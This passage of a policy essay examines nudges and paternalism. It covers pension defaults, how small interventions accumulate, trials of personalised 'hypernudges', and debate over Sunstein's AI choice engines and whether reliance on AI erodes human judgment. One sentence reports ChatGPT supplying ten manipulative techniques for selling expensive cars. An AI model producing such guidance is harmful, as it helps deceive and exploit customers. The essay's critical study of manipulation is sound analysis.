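A British law of 2026 comes close to the last step in the sequence. The Pension Schemes Act, which IPE magazine reports became law on 29 April, lets the government require the default funds that hold automatically enrolled savings to keep minimum levels of investment in particular kinds of assets. The Act isn't paternalist, because it binds the funds rather than the savers and its main purpose is to direct investment. But automatic enrolment had collected the savings of millions of people, many of whom never chose a fund, and this gave the government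 something new to control. Rizzo and Whitman concentrated on paternalist policies becoming stricter, whereas here a default that Parliament introduced for savers' benefit became useful for another purpose.

Parliament also showed that legislators can limit such a power. Professional Pensions' *Parliament agrees Pension Schemes Bill paving way for Royal Assent* reports that the government can't use it before 2028 or apply it to more than 10 per cent of a default fund. The power lapses if unused by 2032 and otherwise ends in 2035. The law firm CMS adds that ministers promised to use it only once, and only if doing so passes a test of savers' interests.

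The next decision in Britain is about contribution rates. An official Pensions Commission estimates that 15 million people are saving too little, and will make recommendations in early 2027. The director of a research centre at Standard Life, a pension provider, wants the minimum to rise from 8 to 12 per cent. Rizzo and Whitman predicted that financial firms would ask for larger savings requirements, though a firm's interest in a policy doesn't make it wrong. *Britain is undersaving for retirement warns Pensions Commission* reports that the government has ruled out any change before the next election. So far, the evidence supports a limited version of the slippery slope, in which defaults spread and grow but people keep the right to refuse them.

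### When no single step is to blame

Even if every opt-out survives and no official ever abuses a power, people might still object to the interventions taken together. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a mild despotism suited to democracies, in which a government that looks after everyone's comfort covers society with "a network of small complicated rules, minute and uniform". It seldom forces people to act, but it constantly hinders them. Tocqueville thought that control over minor matters was especially dangerous because people meet it every day without being provoked to resist, and eventually give up using their own will.

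Unlike the rules Tocqueville was writing about, nudges leave people free to refuse, but refusing takes time. In an invented example, public bodies set 200 defaults for a woman called Ruth, including her pension, diet and energy tariff. Each takes three minutes to refuse, so an official who checks any one of them will correctly conclude that refusing it is easy, even though refusing all 200 would take ten hours.

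The official is wrong to treat three minutes as nothing. If he ignores every task that takes less than, say, five minutes, he will approve any number of defaults, because he will count their total burden as zero. If he counts three minutes for each of the 200 defaults, he gets ten hours, which he can compare with the benefits. Ruth may also want to refuse only five defaults, which would take her fifteen minutes once she had found them.

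A planner who counts every cost can still go wrong if the cost changes as interventions add up. In a second invented example, each intervention raises welfare by 3. The first costs 0.1 in lost liberty, the second 0.2, and the nth 0.1n. The planner measured the cost once, at the beginning, and always charges 0.1. After n interventions the true balance is

3n − 0.05n(n + 1),

whereas the planner's accounts show 3n − 0.1n.

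| Interventions | Total gain | True cost | True balance | Planner's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 5.5 | 24.5 | 29 |
| 30 | 90 | 46.5 | 43.5 | 87 |
| 60 | 180 | 183 | −3 | 174 |

The planner should stop after 30 interventions, because the next would bring a loss of 3.1 and a gain of only 3. It continues because it calculates a net gain of 2.9 from each one. By the sixtieth, people are worse off than if it had never started, although the planner has recorded a large total gain.

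Small steps alone don't produce this result. If every intervention really caused a loss of 0.1, the planner's accounts would be correct and sixty interventions would be twice as good as thirty. Anyone who approves of each step but objects to the total has to show that later steps cause a greater loss than earlier ones, or that the total crosses some threshold.

Law & Liberty's *On Freedom, Paternalism, and Power*, a review of Sunstein's book *On Freedom*, compares nudges to painkillers. Each dose may help a patient, given his pain at the time, yet many doses may leave him worse off than if he had taken few or none. This can happen because a body that has absorbed nine tablets reacts differently to the tenth. Whether the comparison holds for nudges depends on how they change one another's effects.

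### What could make the cost rise

The accumulation of small interventions is clearest with money. According to the IFS, a minimum contribution of 12 per cent on earnings between £6,240 and £65,000 would reduce the take-home pay of the lowest-earning third by 1.2 per cent, if employers passed their whole share on through lower wages. Charging the 12 per cent from the first pound of earnings would reduce it by 4.0 per cent. If other agencies added default contributions of the same size for sick pay, care in old age and children's education, each would come out of less take-home pay than the one before. A low-paid worker might cover the first by going out less, but have to turn off the heating to cover the last.

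Attention may run out in a similar way. Ruth can check ten defaults carefully, but if she has 200, she will probably stop reading the notices. She will then suffer the full harm of any default that doesn't suit her, instead of spending three minutes refusing it. The defence of nudges as easy to resist depends on people noticing them, and every new default makes this less likely.

Interventions can also interfere with one another. Rizzo and Whitman cite the economist Gregory Besharov's observation that people who overestimate their future needs may save more, which partly offsets their impatience. A campaign that corrects the overestimate could leave them saving too little. Separate trials of a budgeting app and a pension default would miss effects like this. Interactions can also help, however, so they don't always add to the harm.

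Some of the harm that builds up is to a person's abilities rather than her money or time. She may get worse at controlling herself when others do it for her, as Fishbach and Trope's experiments suggest, or her judgment may weaken from lack of practice. The experiments tested one outside pressure at a time, so they don't show whether the twentieth does more damage than the first.

A threshold would work differently. Ruth may not mind how many of her affairs run on defaults as long as she feels she is running her own life, but at some number she may stop feeling that, and nobody could say which default made the difference. Whitman and Rizzo use the ancient puzzle of the heap to explain why officials find it hard to draw a line. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although a single grain is clearly not one. The puzzle is also a reply to the claim that there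 can't be a loss because no single default caused one.

The Law & Liberty review argues that the power to choose the whole set of nudges is another source of harm. If officials may nudge people whenever this improves their welfare, they may also nudge badly informed voters, whose mistakes can do far more harm than a poor choice of lunch. They could word referendum questions to steer voters or adjust the boundaries of electoral districts. In the review's example, each such nudge does some good, but together they produce a coalition strong enough to write dictatorial powers into the constitution. The example is extreme, and Sunstein's requirements of public debate and independent monitoring would probably stop it early. But it shows that someone who controls many nudges can do things that nobody could do with one. Ruth would need just as long to refuse 200 defaults if each came from a separate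 body, but then nobody would have that power.

The time Ruth spends could also fall. She might get quicker at refusing, and a single button that refused everything would cut ten hours to a few seconds. Defaults that suit her save time, because otherwise she would have to make 200 decisions herself. If these savings are large enough, the two-hundredth default could take up less of her time than the first.

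Rizzo and Whitman and the Law & Liberty review give reasons why the harms might grow as nudges accumulate, but they don't measure the growth. The accumulation argument is therefore a reason to check the total harm, but it doesn't prove that the total is too high. Trials of one nudge at a time can't check the total if they count only the effect on the welfare target and assume a fixed loss of liberty. A better trial would give some people no nudges and others the complete set, then ask both groups how their lives were going. This would be harder where software personalises the nudges, since no two people would receive the same set.

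## Personalised nudges sent by public agencies

Software can choose a different nudge for each person and replace it when their behaviour changes, whereas a pension default is the same for every saver. Yeung (2017) coined the term "hypernudge" for this kind of steering.

### The loop behind a hypernudge

Yeung, a legal scholar, compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle in the same way, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route, follows the car, and suggests another route when the driver misses a turn or traffic builds up. The driver can ignore both, but only the map adapts to her. A hypernudge works by repeating the same steps:

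1. Collect data about the person and her surroundings.
2. Predict what she will do and how she would react to different prompts.
3. Adjust what she sees.
4. Measure what she does next.
5. Add the result to the data and start again.

What each person sees depends partly on data about everyone else, and whoever runs the system can store that person's data and use them for other purposes. Yeung was writing mainly about companies such as Google and Facebook, which can steer millions of people at once for profit. A public agency may have better motives, but it also holds tax, health and benefit records, and people can't switch to another provider.

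Mills (2022), in *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback. On this definition, a personalised message isn't a hypernudge. Some American school districts, for example, sent texts telling students who hadn't started their financial aid applications to begin, and those who had started to finish. A short computer script could do this. A hypernudge is the whole system that selects which texts, screens and defaults a person sees next. Most field studies test single messages, so they provide more evidence about the parts of a hypernudge than about the whole system.

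Mills also sets out the main argument for personalising nudges, which is that people differ, so a nudge that helps most of them can harm the rest. A savings default, for instance, may be bad for someone with high-interest debts. A system with data on her debts could exempt her from it.

### Predicting who will respond

American students have to renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018 the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural design organisation, ran two randomised trials of text and email reminders with more than 53,000 community college students. The reminders raised the share who renewed by the June deadline from 37 to 43 per cent in the first year and from 38 to 50 per cent in the second.

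In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024) asked which students the university should remind if it could remind only some of them. Ordinary software can use past records to identify the students most at risk of missing the deadline, but those students may not respond to a reminder. Suppose that a reminder raises Maya's chance of renewing from 5 to 6 per cent and Leo's from 50 to 62 per cent. A system that targets risk will choose Maya, although reminding Leo would raise the expected number of renewals by twelve times as much.

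To find students like Leo, the university needs to estimate the effect of a reminder on students with given characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Y(1) is 1 if a student would renew on time after a reminder and 0 if not, and Y(0) is the same without a reminder. Nobody can observe both for one student, because she either gets a reminder or doesn't. A causal forest gets round this by comparing similar students:

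1. Start with a trial that sent reminders at random, so that any difference between similar students with and without one is probably due to the reminder.
2. Take a random sample of these students and split it in two by some characteristic, such as age or grades. Choose the split that makes the effect of the reminder differ most between the two groups.
3. Keep splitting the groups in the same way until they become too small. The result is one "tree".
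4. Repeat this with new random samples. Athey and colleagues grew 3,000 trees.
5. For a new student, find the past students who most often land in the same group as she does, and give them the most weight. Her estimated response is the weighted renewal rate of those who got a reminder, minus the rate of those who didn't.

Athey and colleagues then used the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if the university had reminded only half of the students.

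| How the university chooses half of the students | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Least likely to renew without a reminder | Less than a third |
| At random | Half |
| Largest response, estimated by causal forest | 68% |
| Largest response, estimated by a simpler model | About 75% |

Targeting the students at greatest risk of not renewing did worse than choosing students at random. Reminders seem to work best on people who are already close to acting, and some of the students at risk had left college. The simpler model did best because it assumed that reminders have little effect on students who are almost certain to renew or almost certain not to, so it had less to estimate from noisy data.

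A rule that targets the largest response therefore gives the lowest priority to the students who most need help. That makes sense if the university can only offer a reminder. If it wants those students to get their aid, it probably has to offer them something stronger, such as an appointment with an adviser.

### Helping people claim money they are owed

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States paid families stimulus money and a larger Child Tax Credit through the tax system. Many of the poorest families had never needed to file a tax return, so they risked missing payments worth over $3,000 to an average household with children. *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2025) reports four randomised trials of messages about this money, run with California's social services department and involving 542,804 people.

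Recorded phone calls raised the share of people who filed through a simplified website within a week from 0.09 to 0.23 per cent. Emails raised it from about 0.4 to 2.4 per cent. In a third trial, during the normal tax season, text messages raised the share who filed state tax returns by half a percentage point, from 69 per cent. These effects are small, but an email costs a third of a cent, and every dollar spent on emails brought families nearly $8,900. Linos and colleagues estimate that messages to everyone eligible in their trials would have brought in about $4.3 million.

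More elaborate methods added little. No style of message was consistently better than another. Texts did not have a significantly larger effect on people who hadn't filed a tax return in earlier years, though they had more reason to act. Phone calls from trained staff cost $1,057 for each extra return, compared with $142 for a text with a helpline number.

These messages are the best case for nudges by public bodies. They told poor families about money the law already entitled them to, and anyone could ignore them. Under Le Grand's definition they don't count as paternalism, because the families still made the judgment themselves. The messages also made many people aware of a choice they didn't know they had.

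Reminders don't always work. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a US government unit, reports that extra messages and phone calls had no effect on how many people in Norfolk, Virginia, renewed Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes.

### How much targeting adds

In other trials, targeting made more difference. *Catch me if you can* (Hauser, Greene and DeCelles, 2025) studied 9,833 people who claimed unemployment benefits from an American state over three weeks in 2016. Claimants had to say each week whether they had worked. If someone in the treatment group answered no, they saw a pop-up message, such as one saying that 98 or 99 out of 100 people in the county reported their earnings accurately. An algorithm gave every claim a fraud risk score from 1 to 100, based on factors such as the claimant's last job and behaviour on the website.

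Across all claimants, the messages had no significant effect. Claimants with scores of 80 or more disclosed earnings in 7.07 per cent of claims in the treatment group, compared with 3.52 per cent in the control group. The state had assigned the messages at random, and Hauser and colleagues used the scores only to sort the results. However, an agency could use the scores to decide who sees a message.

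Risk was a good guide to whom to nudge here, because only people with earnings to declare could change their answer, but it was a bad guide for student aid, where a reminder could not help many of those at risk. An agency can't tell in advance whether risk will be a good guide, so it needs a randomised trial before it starts targeting.

Energy companies use nudges partly on behalf of the state, since many American states require them to help customers save energy. Eversource, the largest electric utility in New England, sends households reports that compare their electricity use with that of similar neighbours. *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment* (Knittel and Stolper, 2025) analysed 15 trials of these reports with 902,581 customers. The reports reduced electricity use by an average of 1 per cent, or 9 kilowatt hours a month, but the estimated reductions for individual households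 ranged from about 1 to 33 kilowatt hours. If Eversource had used a causal forest to send reports only where the expected benefit exceeded the cost, the net benefit to society would have been three to five times as large. A model that used only households' past electricity use did almost as well, so most of this gain didn't require detailed personal profiles.

Flu vaccination gives a clearer test of personalised wording. In *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, Shchetkina and Berman (2024) reanalysed two large trials of text messages encouraging people to get a flu shot. The messages served a public goal, though they came from two Pennsylvania health systems and Walmart's pharmacies rather than public agencies. Shchetkina and Berman used 70 per cent of each dataset to train software to choose the most suitable message for each person, and the rest to estimate what would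 happen if everyone got the message chosen for them.

| | Health systems | Walmart |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 74,811 | 689,693 |
| Different messages | 19 | 22 |
| Vaccination rate with the best single message | 31.5% | 31.2% |
| Vaccination rate with personalised messages | 37.3% | 32.4% |
| Relative gain from personalising | 18% | 4% |

These results are for the best of five methods. The other four produced gains of between 3 and 11 per cent in the health systems and at most 3 per cent at Walmart, so the figures for the best method are probably somewhat too high.

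Personalising helps only if different people respond best to different messages. If one message works best for everybody, an agency should send it to everybody, even if the size of its effect varies. The health systems' data made it easier to find such differences, because they included patients' weight, smoking and past vaccinations, which Walmart's did not. The larger gain therefore came with a greater loss of privacy. The software relied heavily on whether a patient was Black, among other characteristics. A public agency that used this rule would have to explain why it chose citizens' messages partly by race.

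### Newer trials

*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Beijing that came closer to a full hypernudge. The researchers sent 233 students in Tsinghua University dormitories weekly reports on their electricity and hot water use. For a third of the students, a language model added suggestions based on their recent use, their answers to a psychological survey and their replies to earlier messages. It updated the suggestions every week for five weeks.

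Students who got these suggestions cut their electricity use by 32.4 per cent from the level before the trial, compared with 14.1 per cent for those who got only a text report. This difference of 18.3 percentage points is much larger than the effects of the American energy reports. The students who got suggestions also saved more hot water, by 9.8 points, but that difference could be due to chance. Only 169 students provided enough data for the electricity result. The participants were also paid volunteers who reported their own meter readings to researchers, so a city that sent similar messages to all its residents should expect smaller savings.

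Singapore's health ministry is testing a personalised tool on a much larger scale, according to Tamil Murasu's *270,000 பேருக்கு ஹெல்தியர் எஸ்ஜி திட்டத்தின் ‘ஏஐ’ உடற்பயிற்சிச் செயலி* (2026). In July 2026 it began a six-month trial, offering about 270,000 people aged 40 to 64 software that draws up weekly exercise plans. The ministry will monitor how much people use the tool, what they think of it and whether it follows safety rules. It could therefore learn that people like their plans without learning whether the plans make them healthier.

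Companies have gone further. *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (2025) describes a trial in which a tax-filing app divided 6.4 million users between ordinary campaigns and messages that an AI system kept adapting throughout the tax season.

A trial by New York City's school system revealed a difficulty that tests on individuals can miss, which is that personal recommendations can cause congestion. Students in the city rank their choices from more than 900 high school programmes. For *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) helped the city send students from certain middle schools a personal list of good programmes near home that were almost certain to admit them. Of the 444 students who got a list, 16.4 per cent applied to a programme on it. Among 822 similar students who got no list, 10.5 per cent applied to a programme the city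 would have recommended to them. No programme rejected a student to whom the city had recommended it.

To achieve that last result, Chiang and colleagues limited how many students could receive each recommendation. If the city had recommended every suitable programme to every eligible student, so many might have applied that programmes would have rejected students with a predicted 99 per cent chance of a place. In simulations, this did most harm to students who had few good programmes nearby. A student's list looks like advice about what is best for her, but it also depends on what the city has recommended to others. The limit seems fair, since the advice would be wrong without it, but the city should tell families about it.

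### Are weak nudges a weak threat?

Hausman argued that nudges are too weak to threaten autonomy much. Evidence from trials of personalised messages mostly supports him. Letting software choose among 22 messages for each Walmart customer raised the estimated vaccination rate by about one percentage point. Most people in these trials did what they would have done anyway, and many of those who changed their behaviour were probably glad of the reminder.

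Most of the trials chose a message once and measured the result within weeks or months, so the evidence doesn't cover a system that runs for years and controls much of what a person sees. Longer exposure won't necessarily weaken the effect of a nudge, since the effect of the energy reports grew from an average of 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent in the third year. No one has tested what happens when several agencies personalise their nudges to the same person at once.

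Some objections don't depend on the size of the effect. Yeung describes two ways critics think nudges can be manipulative. One is that the nudger may have a bad purpose. Facebook, for example, altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users without telling them, to see whether emotions spread from person to person. The other is that even a nudge with a good purpose may bypass people's judgment by exploiting flaws in their reasoning instead of giving them reasons.

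A manipulative message that fails is still an attempt to manipulate, just as a lie is still a lie when nobody believes it. A message can also have a large effect without being manipulative. For example, telling a family that it can claim $3,000 gives it a good reason to file a tax return.

By this standard, most of the messages in the trials were fairly harmless. One text told New York students that they could reuse last year's tax information, which was simply useful. Another told them not to "miss out on free money", which plays on people's tendency to mind losses more than they value equal gains. But the students could see what the text was meant to do, and the money was real. The message about honest neighbours in the unemployment trial is acceptable if the figure was accurate; otherwise, the state deceived claimants, even if hardly any of them changed their answers.

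Targeting can make a manipulative message worse. A causal forest can be used to identify the people whose behaviour a message is likely to change most. This only saves effort when the message is a reminder about unclaimed money, but when the message works by frightening people, it singles out those who are most easily frightened.

### What people can't see

People who get a personalised message can usually see its wording but not why they were sent it. In the unemployment trial, the state kept the details of its algorithm confidential so that claimants couldn't learn to cheat it. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge the worry about manipulation, but reply that the state didn't treat a high score as evidence of fraud or take any action because of it, and left the decision to the claimant. This is a good reply if the alternative is an investigation or a fine, but it holds only as long as the agency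 uses the scores for nothing else. A claimant who doesn't know she has a score can't correct it or object to a new use.

People may also find it hard to notice that there is a system. Everyone in a canteen can see that salad is the default, and they can complain about it together, but personalised messages reach people separately. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) used the Walmart data to design new rules for assigning messages, and under these rules each message went to fewer than 9 per cent of patients. Two patients picked at random would have the same message less than one time in eleven, and neither could tell from her own phone what other patients' messages said.

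This makes it harder to refuse. Mills argues that hypernudges burden people with working out how to avoid them, trying to understand them, and putting up with being experimented on. Eversource's customers can stop their energy reports, but Knittel and Stolper say it is unclear how many know this. The Beijing students had agreed to take part in a study, but didn't learn until the end that other students were getting different messages. In both cases people could leave, but they lacked some of the information they needed to decide whether to do so.

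Hidden selection also matters for freedom as non-domination, even if every message does good. Voters and journalists can examine a single default and demand a change, but they can't do this with thousands of combinations of message and recipient that only the agency can see. An agency could fix much of this problem by publishing all its messages, the data it uses, the rule that matches messages to people, and the results for different groups. It could also let people ask why they got a particular message, or choose the standard version instead.

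Publishing the rule would do little harm in a campaign like California's, where the agency has nothing to hide. Publication is harder in fraud detection, because it might help people avoid being caught. An independent auditor could instead inspect the rule in private, and the agency could still tell claimants that it scores them and how it uses the scores.

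## Sunstein's AI choice engines and the objection from judgment

Sunstein proposes software, which he calls a choice engine, to help people with a whole decision, such as which car to buy or which pension plan to join. People tell it about themselves and what they want, and it recommends one or more options. A reminder, by contrast, encourages one action that an agency has already picked. Sunstein set out the idea of choice engines in *Brave New World?* (2024), which a law journal published in 2025, and returned to it in *Liberal AI* (2026).

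A simple choice engine gives a shopper a short list of products that meet their requirements, such as laptops that cost under $1,200, weigh less than three pounds and run for eight hours. Sunstein is mainly interested in AI engines that the law authorises or requires, and that recommend what people would choose if they were well informed and free of behavioural biases.

### Why uniform measures miss people

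Sunstein begins with evidence that treating everyone alike often helps the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on those who struggle with it, who are the people the labels are mainly meant for. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks follow the same pattern. The average person in a large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing these warnings, and some households would pay not to receive home energy reports.

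A government therefore can't tell from the average change in behaviour whether a measure has made people better off. Calorie labels might reduce the average lunch by 50 calories because healthy people eat less, while people who are ill from overeating order the same as before and feel ashamed. A choice engine that could distinguish these groups could leave the first alone and offer the second something more useful than a calorie label.

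### Costs that people impose on their future selves

An internality is a cost that someone imposes on her future self, unlike an externality, which falls on other people. Sunstein thinks a major cause of internalities is present bias, giving the future less weight than any reasonable discount rate would. He cites a study in which car buyers treated $1.00 of future fuel costs like 16 to 39 cents on the price of the car.

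Suppose an efficient car costs $2,000 more than a similar model, and the fuel it saves is worth $5,000 in today's money. A buyer with this bias values the saving at between $800 and $1,950, so she chooses the cheaper car and ends up $3,000 worse off, a loss known as an internality. A choice engine could count the full fuel saving, label three cars Good, Better and Best, and still let her look at all the others.

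Governments already count losses of this kind. In 2012 the US Department of Transportation projected that new fuel economy standards would bring $633 billion in benefits over fifteen years, about 84 per cent of it from drivers' savings on fuel. Sunstein thinks such standards may be justified, but he calls mandates crude because some people knowingly prefer a large car. A choice engine could reduce the same internality without taking that car off the market.

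Sunstein admits that the evidence of bias is mixed. Buyers respond to changes in petrol prices, and in one study, telling them more about fuel economy didn't change which cars they chose. If most buyers already give fuel costs the right weight, a choice engine that "corrects" them will make their choices worse.

### From mild to highly paternalistic engines

Sunstein's choice engines vary in how paternalistic they are. A pension engine that only lists suitable plans isn't paternalistic. A mildly paternalistic engine enrols each employee in the plan that seems best for her but lets her opt out easily. A moderately paternalistic engine puts obstacles in front of bad plans, such as extra clicks or a prompt to confirm her choice. A highly paternalistic engine forbids every plan except the one it selects, or makes the others extremely difficult to get.

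Sunstein wants people to keep a high degree of freedom, but says that the presumption in favour of free choice "is only a presumption" and that large internalities can defeat it. This should worry anyone who takes Rizzo and Whitman's slippery-slope argument seriously, because replacing a default pension with a compulsory one would normally take a new law, whereas an agency with a choice engine might only need to change a setting.

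He also concedes that engines may have little information about a person beyond her age and income, or have biases of their own, and that their designers may want her money. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, it listed ten techniques, starting with showing customers even more expensive cars first. He wants laws against deception and hidden fees, and perhaps a ban on options that are clearly worse than others on offer. He leaves open whether designers should count as fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests.

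### McCord's reply

Most of these dangers come from bad engines. Brendan McCord, who founded the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI and human autonomy, is more worried about good ones. His argument in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, published in 2026, runs roughly as follows:

1. People develop judgment by making choices, and it weakens when they stop.
2. A choice engine weighs the options for its user, by a standard of "unbiased" choice that she did not set.
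3. The better its recommendations are, the more sensible it is to follow them. As she follows them her judgment declines, which makes following them more sensible still.
4. She needs judgment to know when to opt out.
5. She therefore keeps the right to opt out but gradually loses the ability to use it.

McCord argues that Sunstein answers Mill's argument from knowledge but neglects his argument from practice. He makes a similar complaint about Sunstein's use of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who defended markets as a way of using knowledge scattered among millions of people. Although AI might gather that knowledge better than markets do, McCord argues that much of it doesn't exist until people face uncertainty and live with the results of their choices.

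An invented example shows how the third and fourth steps work together. An engine picks the right product for Nora 90 per cent of the time. She would manage 80 per cent herself, so she lets it choose. Without practice, her success rate falls by five percentage points a year, reaching 50 per cent after six years. The engine's owner then starts taking commissions from sellers, and the engine's success rate drops to 60 per cent. At the beginning, Nora would have done better to ignore such an engine. Now it is still right more often than she is, and she is less likely to notice that it has changed.

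The second step is strongest where an apparent bias may be a value. Any pension engine needs a discount rate, and Sunstein assumes that a rational person cares about her whole life. He acknowledges that someone could see herself at 70 as almost a different person. Designers who treat this attitude as present bias take a side in a philosophical dispute, and Le Grand would say that they overrule her aims. They could publish the rate and let her change it, which would answer much of the objection, at least for users who check it.

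### Does reliance on AI reduce skill?

McCord's argument depends on Nora's success rate falling. He cites three studies, but only one measured what people could do after losing access to AI.

That study, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), tested AI help with mathematics on nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*). Compared with the control group, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems but 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. McCord leaves out the third group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers and for whom the harm largely disappeared.

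The second study found that 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that they thought it had made them 20 per cent faster, a gap of 39 percentage points. McCord puts the gap at 43 because he uses the 24 per cent speedup they had predicted beforehand. The study measured speed with AI, not skill without it, and the slowdown is out of date. METR (2026), which ran the study, thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026.

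In METR's follow-up, which is more relevant to reliance, between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers held back some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. But programmers who prefer to work with AI may well still be able to work without it.

McCord's third study found that people who knew more about AI were worse at judging their own performance with it. This supports his claim that users may not notice what is happening to them, but it doesn't show that they lost any skill.

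Newer experiments give him better evidence. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent in the control group. The second experiment tested everyone's ability first, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

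| Group in the second experiment | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but didn't use it | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 77% | 7% |

The people in the first three groups chose how to use the assistant, so the differences between the groups may partly reflect the kind of people in each. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, too short for anyone to forget how to do fractions. It is more likely that people who asked for answers missed the practice, or that they had come to expect help and stopped trying.

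In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people used AI more when it cost less, and that those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Choice engines are meant to make help almost free. Still, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

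### From homework to life choices

A fraction problem has a right answer, and a student can practise on a dozen in a quarter of an hour. Most people choose a car every few years and a career once or twice, so they get little practice at either that a choice engine could replace. McCord's argument therefore depends on judgment being a general ability, which people build up over many choices and carry from one kind to another. The experiments with fractions and puzzles don't test whether judgment carries over in this way.

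The closest evidence comes from a study of what people ask chatbots. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 68,000 prompts from public records and 140,000 from 52 volunteers, looking for requests for AI to settle a personal question, such as whether to leave a partner, rather than supply information or lay out the options. These requests became more common between 2023 and 2026. The volunteers underestimated how often they made them, and many were unhappy when they found out.

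This fits McCord's claim that deference grows unnoticed. But Cheng and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's judgment had declined, and the volunteers could evidently still judge their own habits, since many resolved to change them. People also reject some AI advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes one experiment in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships, but another in which they seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

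Some users go much further. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a person who, over several weeks, asked AI to make decisions about work, relationships, daily activities and basic self-care. McCord fears this condition, though it isn't clear whether AI causes it or attracts people who already find decisions hard.

Life choices also raise a problem separate from declining skill. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account of big decisions, which change the person who makes them and often can't be reversed. An engine could estimate a student's chance of getting into medical school, but it couldn't tell her how much she would value her life as a doctor, because medicine may change what she wants. There may be no fact about what an informed and unbiased version of her would choose, since becoming informed would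 make her a different person. This is a better reason than loss of skill to keep choice engines away from such decisions, but it doesn't apply to ordinary purchases such as fridges.

### Engines that train judgment

Bastani and colleagues' chatbot that gave hints suggests that a choice engine need not weaken its users. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI can support students' ability to manage their own learning if its rules forbid giving answers and it focuses on strategy and reflection.

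A pension engine could work similarly. It might ask Nora to rank the plans herself, show her where her ranking conflicts with what she said she wanted, and only then reveal its own recommendation. Sunstein's proposal allows for this, since he imagines a "Tell Me Everything" engine alongside a "Keep It Simple" one.

Many people would choose the simple version. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 per cent of those with an assistant said they used it mainly to get answers. An agency could remove the simple version, but making people practise for their own good is also paternalism. Making the slower version the default would be a reasonable compromise for decisions that people will face again. It makes less sense for a pension plan that someone chooses once and wants to forget.

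### Delegation, doctors and financial advisers

Sunstein's best reply to McCord is that handing over a decision can be an exercise of freedom. In *Second-Order Agency* (2024) he distinguishes making a choice from deciding whether to make it. A woman who tells her doctor to pick the treatment has decided not to choose, and anyone who forces her to choose overrides that decision.

This works well when she has picked the engine, understands its purpose and can dismiss it, but less well when a law requires the engine and an employer switches it on, because then she has delegated nothing. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) points out that someone whose judgment has gradually passed to a machine may be entirely satisfied, so her consent is poor evidence that she still runs her own life.

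McCord's premises also seem to count against relying on doctors. Patients get no practice at diagnosis, their doctors know far more than they do, and the better a doctor is, the more sensible it is to defer to her. Yet hardly anyone thinks medicine has made patients less free. One reason is that judging an adviser usually takes less skill than doing the adviser's job. People who can't cook, for example, can recognise a bad restaurant. This weakens McCord's fourth step, though least for pensions, where a bad plan may take thirty years to show.

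A doctor also advises on only one part of life, and her patients can get a second opinion from someone trained elsewhere. She owes them duties that courts enforce. Kolt (2026) applies agency law to AI systems that act for people and finds the familiar problems of unequal information, wide discretion and doubtful loyalty, but argues that the usual solutions have limits when the agent is a machine.

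McCord's objection is therefore strongest against a single system that advises on everything, especially if its rivals were trained on the same data and give the same answers. It would apply equally to a human adviser who chose someone's job, diet, investments and spouse. It is fairly weak against an engine that only advises on pensions.

### Koralus's alternative

The philosopher Philipp Koralus wants AI to help people reason without steering them to an answer. Koralus (2025) objects in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that personalised nudges serve whoever controls the system. A health agency may want to show someone a gruesome picture when he reaches for a soda, but he would be unlikely to buy an assistant that did so. Koralus's laboratory at Oxford runs an annual lecture series with McCord's institute, so the two critics are not entirely independent.

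Koralus takes a good philosophy tutor as his model. She makes sure that students face the important questions but lets them disagree with her conclusions. The aim is what he calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning. A judgment is in this state if the person would still hold it after considering an appropriate range of questions, whether or not he has considered them. In Koralus's example, a hurried customer of a food delivery app would normally order fish and vegetables, and would stand by that choice on reflection. A banner showing today's most popular dish makes him afraid of missing out, so he orders that dish instead. He still has all his options, but the banner has led him to a choice he wouldn't endorse on reflection.

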